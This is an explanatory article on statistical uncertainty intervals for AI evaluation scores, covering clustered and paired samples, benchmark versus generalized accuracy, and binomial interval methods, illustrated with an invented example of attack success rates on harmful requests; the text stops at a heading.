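# Statistical uncertainty intervals for AI evaluations with paired or clustered samples

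## What does an interval around an evaluation score mean?

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do, or what people can make it do. The evaluator gives the system a list of questions, tasks or harmful requests, a judge marks each result, and the score is the average mark. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule such as matching an answer key, or another AI model. Developers use these scores to choose between systems, and outside testers use them to assess risk. A score of 82% on a mathematics test depends partly on the system's ability and partly on chance, including which questions were on the list and how the system happened to answer them that day. A statistical interval is a range around the score that indicates how far this chance variation could have moved it.

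Many published evaluations leave the range out. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and treating the model with the higher figure as better. Chandrahas reanalysed a public comparison of nine language models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking, 3 were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the nine models. The models in those three pairs may well differ, but the results do not establish which is better.

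### Items, attempts and the standard error

An *item* is one question, task or harmful request in an evaluation, and an *attempt* is one run of a system on one item. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), uses the terms "test item" and "trial". Evaluators often make several attempts at each item because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Part of that variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. But NAAIMES warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider's computers batch requests together.

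When the items are attacks, the usual score is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful. The rate may be per attempt or per item, and the two can give quite different percentages from the same data.

Now suppose an evaluator could build the same kind of test many times over, with fresh items and fresh answers each time. The scores would scatter around some central value. The *standard error* is the estimated standard deviation of that scatter. In practice the evaluator has only one run and has to estimate the scatter from inside it, since the spread among the individual results indicates how much an average of that many results would move. For independent items that the judge marks right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the textbook formulas, where *s* is the score and *n* the number of items:

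standard error = √( *s* (1 − *s*) / *n* )

95% confidence interval = *s* ± 1.96 × standard error

The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve), which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. By the Central Limit Theorem, averages of many independent results approximately follow this curve. One of Miller's fictional models scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions. Its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the *margin*, the distance from the score to either end of the interval, is about 1.3 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

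The margin covers only the variation that would appear if the evaluation were repeated. A judge that mislabels polite refusals as successful attacks will do so in every repetition, so the interval can be narrow even though the score is wrong. The same problem arises if the model was trained on the test questions. Adding more items will not fix these errors, so evaluators have to check for them separately.

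### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence interval is usually defined as an interval from a procedure whose intervals have a 95% probability, over repeated samples, of containing the true value, whatever that value is (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*). The 95% is a property of the procedure, and any single computed interval either contains the true value or does not. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether one could say that a particular computed interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, and replied that "the answer is obviously in the negative".

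Morey and colleagues make the point with a deliberately silly procedure. It compares two independent measurements of some quantity. If the first is larger, it reports an interval containing every number; otherwise it reports an empty interval. Half of these intervals contain the true value, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Yet anyone who sees one of the intervals knows for certain whether it contains the true value.

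A procedure's *coverage* is the share of repetitions in which its interval contains the true value. A 95% interval is meant to have 95% coverage, but its actual coverage can differ. Nobody can check this on a real benchmark, where the true value is unknown, but researchers can check it in a simulation, where they set the true value themselves. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) picked true success rates at random, generated thousands of artificial test results from them, built an interval from each set of results and counted how many intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval had a coverage of 92.5%.

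People very often misread confidence intervals, even when they work with them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In the best known study of intervals, 562 Dutch students and researchers marked six statements about a 95% interval as true or false. All six were false, but only about 2% of respondents rejected them all, and experience made practically no difference. The questionnaire has critics, and one of its "false" statements, that we can be 95% confident the true mean lies in the interval, is close to what some textbooks teach. Still, later surveys with the same statements gave similar results. Many researchers also wrongly believe that if they repeated a study many times, 95% of the new averages would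 fall inside the interval they have just computed. In simulations only about 83% do, because the original average and the new ones all have sampling error.

Most readers want an interval to tell them the probability that the true value lies inside it. A *credible interval*, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, does this, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that it requires additional assumptions about which values are plausible. The analyst expresses these assumptions as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the true value before seeing the data. The analyst then updates the prior with the data, and a 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the updated probability. In a simple case from Bowyer and colleagues, the prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *k* successes in *n* independent questions, the updated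 distribution is a Beta distribution, a standard curve on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. The 95% interval runs between the points that cut off 2.5% of the area under the curve at each end.

With plenty of data, the two kinds of interval can be almost the same. For Miller's model, which scored 65.5% on 5,000 questions, both run from about 64.2% to 66.8%. With 20 questions they can differ considerably, and so can two credible intervals that start from different priors. An analyst who had seen five earlier versions of a model score near 60% might reasonably reject a prior that treats 5% and 95% as equally plausible.

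Morey and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using confidence intervals in the way their modern advocates recommend, because the definition of these intervals differs from how people usually read them. That conclusion seems too strong for ordinary evaluation scores, where confidence intervals and Bayesian credible intervals often agree. The more practical worry is that both depend on a statistical model that may be wrong. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% coverage holds only over a long series of *valid* applications, in which the model correctly represents how the data arose. In AI evaluations, independence is the assumption that fails most often.

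### Independence, clusters and pairs

Two results are *independent* when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Two tosses of a fair coin are independent because the second has a 50% chance of landing heads even if the first landed heads.

A *cluster* is a group of observations that tend to agree because they share a source. If a pollster asks five members of each of 100 households how they heat their homes, the pollster gets 500 answers but learns about only 100 homes. In AI testing, the common case is a reading test with several questions on each passage. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's lay summary of Miller's paper, points out that several questions on one passage yield less information than the same number of questions on different passages. Repeated attempts at one item also form a cluster, and Miller warns against pooling all the answers as though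 they were independent.

The error from ignoring clusters varies from test to test. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas from language models, uses 1,200 comparisons between pairs of proposals, six from each of 200 sets of related literature. Its first analysis treated the 1,200 pairs as independent. A second kept the six pairs from each set together, and the intervals for the four models came out 11% to 27% wider. Ignoring the clusters would therefore have overstated the precision, but the ranking of the models was the same in both analyses. The amount of widening depends on how strongly the members of a cluster agree and how many members each cluster has. Statisticians express the effect of clustering as a *design effect*, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of the score.

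*Pairing* usually helps the evaluator. To find out whether a diet works, a doctor can weigh the same thirty people before and after it and look at each person's change. The large differences in weight between people then drop out of the calculation. Bowyer and colleagues give the equivalent AI example of testing one model before and after further training. Two different models that answer the same questions are also paired, and the evaluator can work with the *paired difference*, which is one model's score on a question minus the other's.

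Three questions therefore decide which interval fits:

- What is the score meant to estimate?
- What did the people who built the test sample independently?
- If the evaluator is comparing two results, do they share items?

The *estimand* is the quantity that an evaluator wants to estimate. It may be a system's expected score on the fixed items in the test, or its expected score over the wider population of items that the test represents. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The *sampling unit* is whatever the test's builders drew independently, such as an item, a passage or a household. NIST concludes that no single formula fits every evaluation and leaves the evaluator to choose one based on the goal and the data.

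All three questions come up in *MuSeToM* (2026), which tests how language models revise beliefs in response to written cues and compares 18 models with people. Each model answered items repeatedly, so the analysis averaged the answers to each item and gave every item equal weight. The 2,415 items came from only 221 stories, so the analysis computed intervals by resampling whole stories with replacement 10,000 times and measuring how much the result varied. Each comparison used the same items for the human and the model, and the interval for the difference in accuracy lay above zero for all 18 models. Treating every answer as an independent draw would have greatly increased the number of observations and overstated the precision that 221 stories could support.

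### A running example

In this invented example, an evaluator tries each of 100 harmful requests five times on system A and five times on system B, for a total of 500 attempts per system. A judge marks an attempt as a success if the system complies. The table groups the requests by how often they succeeded on A and lists how often those same requests succeeded on B.

| Successes on A, out of 5 | Number of requests | A's total successes | Successes on B, request by request | B's total successes |
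|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 33 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 82 | 0 | 1 on one request, 0 on the other 81 | 1 |
| **All** | **100** | **60 of 500 (12%)** | | **40 of 500 (8%)** |

A's attack success rate is 12% per attempt, and B's is 8%. If the evaluator instead counts a request as a success when at least one attempt at it succeeded, the rates are 18% and 13%.

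Attempts on the same request clearly tend to have the same outcome. Eight requests succeeded on A every time and account for 40 of its 60 successes, while 82 never succeeded. If each of the 500 attempts had been an independent draw with a 12% chance of success, about 53 requests would have had no successes, and five out of five on any request would have been extremely unlikely. Most of the requests that get through A's defences also get through B's.

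Assume for now that the evaluator drew the 100 requests independently from a much larger pool of similar ones. A's 12% still has no single correct margin, because we can reasonably read it as a claim about these 100 requests or about the whole pool. For these 100 requests alone, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, which puts A's success rate between roughly 10.6% and 13.4%. For the whole pool, the margin is about 6 points, which gives a range of roughly 6% to 18%.

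## Does the score describe the test questions themselves or all questions like them?

System A's score of 12% has two ranges because it can estimate two different quantities. The narrow range, 10.6% to 13.4%, is for benchmark accuracy, the rate on these 100 requests. The wide range, roughly 6% to 18%, is for generalized accuracy, the rate over the whole pool. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally separate the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) and warn that some ways of computing benchmark scores give invalid estimates of the scores' uncertainty.

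Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need separate standard errors because they imply different ways of repeating the test. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator runs the same 100 requests again, so only the system's responses can change. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator draws 100 new requests, which may include more or fewer of the kind that A gets wrong. This adds variation from the choice of requests to the variation in responses.

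Evaluators usually compute neither standard error deliberately. They take the standard deviation of the question scores and divide it by √*n*, which NIST calls the simple-average method. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, NIST found that this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The reason is that the standard deviation includes the gap between easy and hard questions, and that gap stays the same every time the evaluator reruns the same questions. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then correctly report that one model does better on these questions, and also that the test has not shown it to be better at questions of this kind. (A mixed model can narrow the generalized interval further,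 at the price of extra assumptions.)

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the mistake of treating a result about the particular words in an experiment as a result about language in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment, which goes back to a 1964 paper by Coleman. Suppose that people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of participants and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. A second experimenter picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results could hold up with new participants if each experimenter kept the same words, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

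In statistics, a *fixed effect* stays constant across the population of interest and a *random effect* varies. The experimenters treated their words as fixed even though a different draw would have changed the answer. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. The corrected tests, however, were very conservative when the items hardly differed from one another.

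The same problem later appeared in brain imaging. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five other people, yet many routinely compare equally small sets of pictures or words. Psycholinguists have largely adopted mixed models to address the problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of a mathematics benchmark, applies Clark's warning to language model testing.

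Ball and colleagues showed how easily a score on one set of test questions can be mistaken for a score on all similar questions. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often the word "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches, using 500 randomly generated lists per condition. With lists of 20 words, it was right 48.2% of the time, and the textbook margin of error for that score is about 4.4 points. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when the researchers put the list before the question instead of after it, and fell to 29.6% when they kept the original wording but replaced mango and peach with airedale and aspidistra.

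The 4.4-point margin on GPT-4's score was correct for lists of mangoes and peaches under one wording, but would have been badly wrong for the general task of counting words in a list. Ball and colleagues therefore treat the usual interval as a lower bound on the uncertainty whenever something else that matters could have varied. The same warning applies to any evaluation that samples one element of the test and fixes the others.

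### Where the variance comes from

Miller separates the two sources of variation by writing the score of one attempt at one item as *x* + *e*. Here *x* is the item's expected score, which for an attack is the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run. The other term, *e*, is the variation due to chance on that attempt, and it averages zero.

Now let the system make *K* attempts at the item. Averaging them leaves *x* alone and divides the variance of *e* by *K*, because the attempts are independent once the item is given. If the evaluator also drew the item at random, then *x* varies from draw to draw. The luck averages zero whatever the item, so it is uncorrelated with *x* and the two variances add. Finally, averaging over *n* independently drawn items divides everything by *n*:

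variance of the score = ( between-item variance + average within-item variance / *K* ) / *n*

The *between-item variance* is the variance of *x*, which measures how much items differ in difficulty. The *within-item variance* is the variance of the scores across attempts at a single item. The standard error for generalized accuracy is the square root of the whole expression. For benchmark accuracy the items don't change, so the first term disappears and the variance is the average within-item variance divided by *nK*.

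If a share *p* of the *K* attempts at an item succeeded, the estimate of that item's within-item variance is *p*(1 − *p*) × *K*/(*K* − 1). The evaluator averages this over all items. To estimate the between-item variance, the evaluator divides that average by *K* and subtracts the result from the variance of the item averages. The subtraction is needed because noise in the item averages makes the items look more different from each other than they are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two models using five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without the correction, the estimates had relative errors of 70%, and resampling up to 2,000 questions did not help.

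### System A

Only 10 of system A's 100 requests had mixed results, so the average within-item variance is small, at 0.025. The variance of the request averages is 0.0865. Subtracting 0.025/5 leaves a between-item variance of 0.0815.

With the requests fixed, the standard error is √(0.025/500) = 0.0071, or 0.71 percentage points. For the wider pool it is √(0.0865/100) = 0.0294, or 2.94 points. The same two variances also predict what other designs would have achieved, assuming that any new requests resemble the existing ones:

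| Design | Total attempts | Standard error for these requests only | Standard error for the wider pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, 1 attempt each | 100 | 1.58 points | 3.26 points |
| 100 requests, 5 attempts each | 500 | 0.71 | 2.94 |
| 100 requests, unlimited attempts | unlimited | 0 | 2.85 |
| 250 requests, 2 attempts each | 500 | 0.71 | 1.94 |
| 500 requests, 1 attempt each | 500 | 0.71 | 1.46 |

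For an evaluator who cares about the wider pool, the four extra attempts at each request reduced the standard error only from 3.26 to 2.94 points, and further repeats could not bring it below 2.85. One attempt at each of 400 different requests, the same total number of attempts, would have reduced it to 1.46.

The first row also illustrates NIST's finding. With one attempt per request, the simple-average method gives a standard error of about 3.26 points, roughly twice the correct figure for these requests alone. The evaluator could not have calculated the correct figure from one attempt per request, because a single result does not show whether the system would do the same thing next time. At least some requests need a second attempt.

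### How much repeated attempts help

System A is an extreme case because its requests nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Miller considers a less extreme case, in which the items' expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the average within-item variance is 1/6, which add up to 1/4 with one attempt per item. Two attempts per item remove a third of this total, four remove half, and six remove five ninths. Even unlimited attempts leave the between-item variance of 1/12, so repeats cannot remove more than two thirds. For system A, the limit is 23%.

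If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single word or letter, the evaluator may be able to read off the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. That probability is the item's expected score, so using it as the score removes the within-item variance without repeated runs. Miller restricts this method to tests where the model answers without first reasoning in writing, which rules out many current evaluations. The method also seems hard to apply to attacks, where a judge has to read a whole response.

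Wang measured both sources of variation in millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. He calls the variation from the choice of questions *data noise*, the variation from the model's varying answers *prediction noise*, and their sum *total noise*. His main finding is that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, which seems to contradict the discussion of system A.

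The two are consistent because Wang measured the noise in the *difference* between two models that answer the same questions. Language models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation in difficulty but not the randomness in individual answers. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from prediction noise was typically around twice that from data noise. He also compared two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. There the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, and he calculates that averaging 36 answers per problem would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per problem. Repeated answers can therefore make a comparison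 of closely related models much more precise while adding almost no precision to a single system's score.

Wang's results also give a rough estimate of how much repeats can reduce the variance of a single model's score. He found that questions' success rates follow a U-shaped Beta curve fairly well, with many questions near 0 or near 1. On the curve he uses, the between-item and within-item variances are equal, so repeats could remove at most half the variance. That limit lies between Miller's two thirds and system A's 23%. All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, and he leaves open whether other kinds of evaluation behave the same way, so an evaluator of attacks should estimate the two variances from the attacks themselves.

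He criticizes error bars that don't specify which noise they include. A curve of test scores during training, for example, shows only prediction noise, because every point uses the same questions. He also faults Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 computer tasks, for reporting only prediction noise. That figure would suit a claim about those tasks, but most leaderboard readers want to know about the ability the tasks are meant to test.

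### Lowering the temperature does not help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation in a model's answers, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower setting. His first example is a true/false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero the model always picks its more likely answer, so its chance of answering each question correctly becomes either 0 or 1. This eliminates the within-item variance but raises the between-item variance from 1/12 to 1/4. With one attempt per question, the total variance is unchanged, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by repeating questions.

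In his second example, the chances of a correct answer range from 1/3 to 1, and changing the temperature also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. The evaluator would therefore be measuring a different quantity, and the between-item variance would be about five times as large.

Wang's measurements agree with the first example. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Evaluators should test a system at temperature zero if users will run it that way, but doing so may not narrow the interval for the wider pool of questions.

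### Splitting a budget between items and attempts

Miller's rule of thumb is to add attempts until the average within-item variance divided by *K* is much smaller than the between-item variance. A real budget also has to take account of prices. Suppose that a new item costs *c*₁ to write and check, and one attempt costs *c*₂ to run and judge. Then *n* items with *K* attempts each cost *n*(*c*₁ + *Kc*₂). Minimizing the variance formula for a fixed total cost gives

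*K* = √( ( *c*₁ / *c*₂ ) × ( average within-item variance / between-item variance ) )

The evaluator rounds *K* to a whole number, with a minimum of 1, then uses as many items as the budget allows. The formula gives more repeats when items are expensive or when the system's behaviour varies a lot across repeats of the same item.

For system A, the ratio of the variances is 0.025/0.0815, or about 0.31. If a new request costs no more than an attempt, as it might when a program generates the requests, the formula gives at most 0.55 and one attempt is best. A second attempt is worthwhile only when a request costs more than about 6.5 times as much as an attempt. The running example's five attempts per request would be best only if a request cost between 65 and 98 times as much as an attempt, which is conceivable when experts write each request by hand and attempts are cheap.

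A design slightly off the optimum is almost as precise for the same money. Suppose a request costs $10 and an attempt costs $1, so the original design cost $1,500. The optimum under the formula is two attempts per request. At that rate, $1,500 would pay for 125 requests and give a standard error of 2.74 points, compared with 2.94 for the original design. One attempt at each of 136 requests would give 2.80. An evaluator can therefore make a sensible decision with only rough estimates of the variances, from a pilot or an earlier test.

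None of this applies if the target is benchmark accuracy. The items are then given, and every extra attempt narrows the interval.

### Are benchmark items a sample of anything?

All the calculations for the wider pool assume that the test questions were drawn from it at random, which is rarely true. Miller asks the reader to imagine this pool as a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. But people who build benchmarks usually write questions, collect them from exams or websites, and throw out the ones that seem too easy. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance*, explains statistical inference with the example of a researcher sampling flowers at random in a rainforest. There is no comparable population of harmful requests in which every possible request has a known chance of selection.

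Psychologists raised a version of this objection against Clark's remedy. Schuurman (2011) summarizes work by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who observed that experimenters do not always sample their words randomly and independently, but often carefully match the words in one condition to those in the other. This matching greatly reduces the bias Clark was worried about. Most AI comparisons go further, since both systems answer the same items. Neither system can then score higher because it got easier questions, but this doesn't establish that the better-scoring system would also do better on other questions.

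If we fully accept the objection and give up the imaginary population, the evaluator can make a claim only about the test items, and the narrow interval is correct. Sometimes that is enough. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose complete list of questions is public, and a company might want to know whether a patch has stopped 100 particular attacks. But an evaluator who rejects the population to get the narrow interval can't then claim that the system resists 88% of harmful requests in general. That is Clark's fallacy again. If the items are not a random sample, the broad claim is weaker, so this cannot justify a smaller margin.

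Limiting the claim to the test items doesn't remove all uncertainty either. *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that a relationship seen in some data may not hold even in the situation where it was observed. Similarly, a benchmark score based on one attempt per item may not match the system's true rate on those items. System A's score from a single pass through the 100 requests would still have a standard error of 1.58 points as an estimate of its true rate on those requests.

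A narrow interval can also make a difference statistically significant when it is too small to matter. Kilgarriff (2005) argues in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* that because language is not random, a test that assumes randomness will almost always find a "significant" departure from it given enough data. Repeated attempts at fixed items can produce the same effect. Wang imagines two models with true success rates of 60% and 61% on every question. With enough answers per question, the difference becomes statistically significant, even if one point has no practical importance. The evaluator has to decide separately how large a difference would matter.

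For broad claims, the most defensible reading of the wider interval is that it shows how much the score would vary if the items had been drawn independently from a population about as varied as they are. Choosing items by hand adds uncertainty that this interval leaves out, so it is better to treat the interval as a minimum. If the selection was biased, the interval will also be centred on the wrong value. For example, if an evaluator filled the list with requests that had already broken earlier systems, the success rate would probably be higher than in the whole pool.

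Evaluators can define the population of questions when they build the test. Ball and colleagues specified the words, the list length and the probabilities, then had a program draw the lists, so anyone could sample from the same population again. A team that tests attacks could assemble a large bank of requests, write down the rules for including one, and draw the test items from the bank at random. The wide interval would then apply to the whole bank. The team would still have to argue separately that the bank resembles what attackers will try.

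## Which interval suits a success rate when every observation is independent?

Suppose the evaluator of system A had made only one attempt at each of the 100 requests, and 12 had succeeded. Each request was drawn independently and contributes one result, so the 100 results are independent. Before the draw, each result had the same chance of success, equal to the success rate over the whole pool. The number of successes therefore follows a *binomial distribution*, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. Statisticians have proposed many intervals for the true success rate, and four of them cover most practical needs.

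### Four ways to build the interval

Statisticians call the textbook interval, *s* ± 1.96 × √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* ), the *Wald interval*. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) traces it back to Laplace in 1812. Most of its problems arise because its standard error is calculated from the score itself. Suppose A's true rate is 12%, but an unlucky draw produces only 6 successes in 100. The low score also makes the estimated standard error too small, so the Wald interval runs from 1.3% to 10.7% and misses the true rate.

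The *Wilson interval*, which apparently first appeared in Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, takes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the score. For each possible true rate *r*, it asks whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of *r*, where the standard error is √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* ). The interval contains every *r* that passes. Its two ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation, ( *s* − *r* )² = *z*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, with *z* = 1.96:

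Wilson interval = ( *s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For the unlucky draw of 6 successes, this gives 2.8% to 12.5%, which does contain 12%. The midpoint of the interval is almost exactly (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 4), where *k* is the number of successes. This is the success rate after adding two successes and two failures, which pulls the score towards 50%. Agresti and Coull proposed a method simple enough for introductory courses, which adds those four observations to the data and then uses the Wald formula.

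The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, does not use the normal curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which *k* or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer successes would have that probability (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*). Software computes these limits as the 2.5% point of Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1) and the 97.5% point of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*). The coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. Many textbooks call the interval "exact", but its coverage is usually above 95% because the number of successes must be a whole number.

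The Bayesian alternative is a credible interval from the *Beta posterior*, the distribution of the success rate after updating the prior with the data. A prior of Beta(*a*, *b*) gives a posterior of Beta(*k* + *a*, *n* − *k* + *b*), so the prior acts like *a* extra successes and *b* extra failures. The uniform prior, under which all rates are equally plausible, has *a* = *b* = 1. The *Jeffreys prior*, also common, has *a* = *b* = ½ and gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Brown and colleagues show that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. It nearly equals a version of Clopper-Pearson that counts only half the probability of the observed number of successes.

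| 95% interval | 12 successes in 100 | 0 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 5.6% to 18.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 7.0% to 19.8% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Two added successes and failures, then Wald | 6.9% to 20.0% | 0% to 8.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.4% to 20.0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 7.0% to 19.8% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 6.7% to 19.4% | 0% to 4.9% |

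For 12 successes in 100 trials, all the alternatives to the Wald interval give similar results. The Wald interval is about as wide as the Wilson interval but sits more than a percentage point lower.

### No successes in 50 attempts

The methods differ most when no attack succeeds, which is the result a developer hopes for. After 0 successes in 50 attempts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the Wald interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Taken literally, that interval would rule out any success rate above zero on the basis of only 50 attempts.

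We can get a sensible upper limit from the probability of seeing no successes. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰. It falls to 2.5% when *r* is 7.1%, which is the Clopper-Pearson limit. The Wilson limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or 3.84/53.84, which is also 7.1%. With a uniform prior, the posterior limit is 7.0%.

The *rule of three* gives a lower figure, 3/50 or 6%, because it is a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% allowance for error on the upper side. The exact limit is 5.8%, the solution to (1 − *r*)⁵⁰ = 5%, and 3/*n* approximates it because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Agresti and Coull give 3.69/*n* as the two-sided equivalent. Both kinds of limit are legitimate, but a report that gives only "an upper limit of 6%" should state that the limit is one-sided. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, an evaluator needs about 300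 independent failures for the one-sided limit and about 370 for the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit.

The Jeffreys upper limit of 4.9% is too low to use. If the true rate were 5%, an evaluator would see no successes in 7.7% of such tests, and the interval would miss the true rate in all of them. Brown and colleagues identify this limit as a cause of poor coverage near zero and replace it with the Clopper-Pearson limit. The interval from the uniform prior has a smaller flaw, which is that its lower limit of 0.05% excludes zero even though no attack succeeded. This happens because the method always cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end. Brown and colleagues set the corresponding Jeffreys limit to zero, and the same fix works here.

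### Why the Wald interval's coverage is erratic

Brown and colleagues calculated the Wald interval's coverage directly from the binomial distribution and found that it jumps up and down as the test grows, rather than improving steadily. At a true success rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% interval is 94.5% with 591 attempts but only 79.2% with 592.

Coverage jumps because the number of successes must be a whole number. If one of 591 attempts succeeds, the upper limit is 0.5006%, just above the true rate of 0.5%. If one of 592 succeeds, the limit is 0.4997%, just below it. About 15% of tests at this rate produce exactly one success, so adding a single attempt makes the intervals from all of these tests miss the true rate. Coverage also jumps at less extreme rates: with 100 attempts, it falls from 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% to 91.1% at 10.7%.

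The Wald interval can have poor coverage even when a sample meets the usual textbook condition of at least 5 or 10 expected successes and as many expected failures. With 40 attempts and a true rate of 50%, the expected numbers are 20 and 20, yet coverage is 91.9%. Even as the number of attempts grows, worst-case coverage under the stricter version of the condition is no better than 92.6%. Brown and colleagues reject the textbook advice for this reason, and because nobody can check the condition without knowing the true rate.

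Agresti and Coull averaged the coverage over all true rates from 0 to 1, giving each rate equal weight:

| Independent observations | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Replacing 1.96 with the slightly larger value from the *t*-distribution, a common correction for small samples, raises the Wald interval's coverage at 100 observations only to 92.6%. When the score is between 15% and 85%, the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval, and its better coverage comes from a better midpoint. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that adding successes and failures produces the longest of the alternative intervals they compared.

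### Average coverage or guaranteed coverage

The case against Clopper-Pearson depends on which kind of coverage we want. Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use intervals care about how often the method is right on average, over many problems with different true rates. Clopper-Pearson is too cautious by that standard, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on at least 95% coverage at every true rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that many practitioners still prefer it.

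Preferring guaranteed coverage can be reasonable in safety work. If a developer has promised that a system's attack success rate is below some limit, coverage that holds only on average across systems with different rates gives little assurance about that system, and a guarantee may be worth a wider interval. The extra width is also modest in a test of ordinary size. For 12 successes in 100 trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval is less than one percentage point wider than the Wilson interval.

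The Wilson interval has no such guarantee, and its coverage is weakest near 0 and 1. Agresti and Coull found that with 100 attempts, coverage falls to 83.8% at a true rate near 0.2%. One success raises the lower limit to 0.18%, so the interval contains a true rate just below that only if there were no successes. Coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of possible rates, so this hardly affects the average, but a well-defended system could easily have a true rate in this region. Fortunately, the intervals that miss here lie entirely above the true rate and so overstate the risk. For evaluators who need the lower limit, Brown and colleagues offer a correction that replaces it with 0.051/*n* when there is one success, or about 0.05% for 100 attempts.

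### The Bowyer simulation

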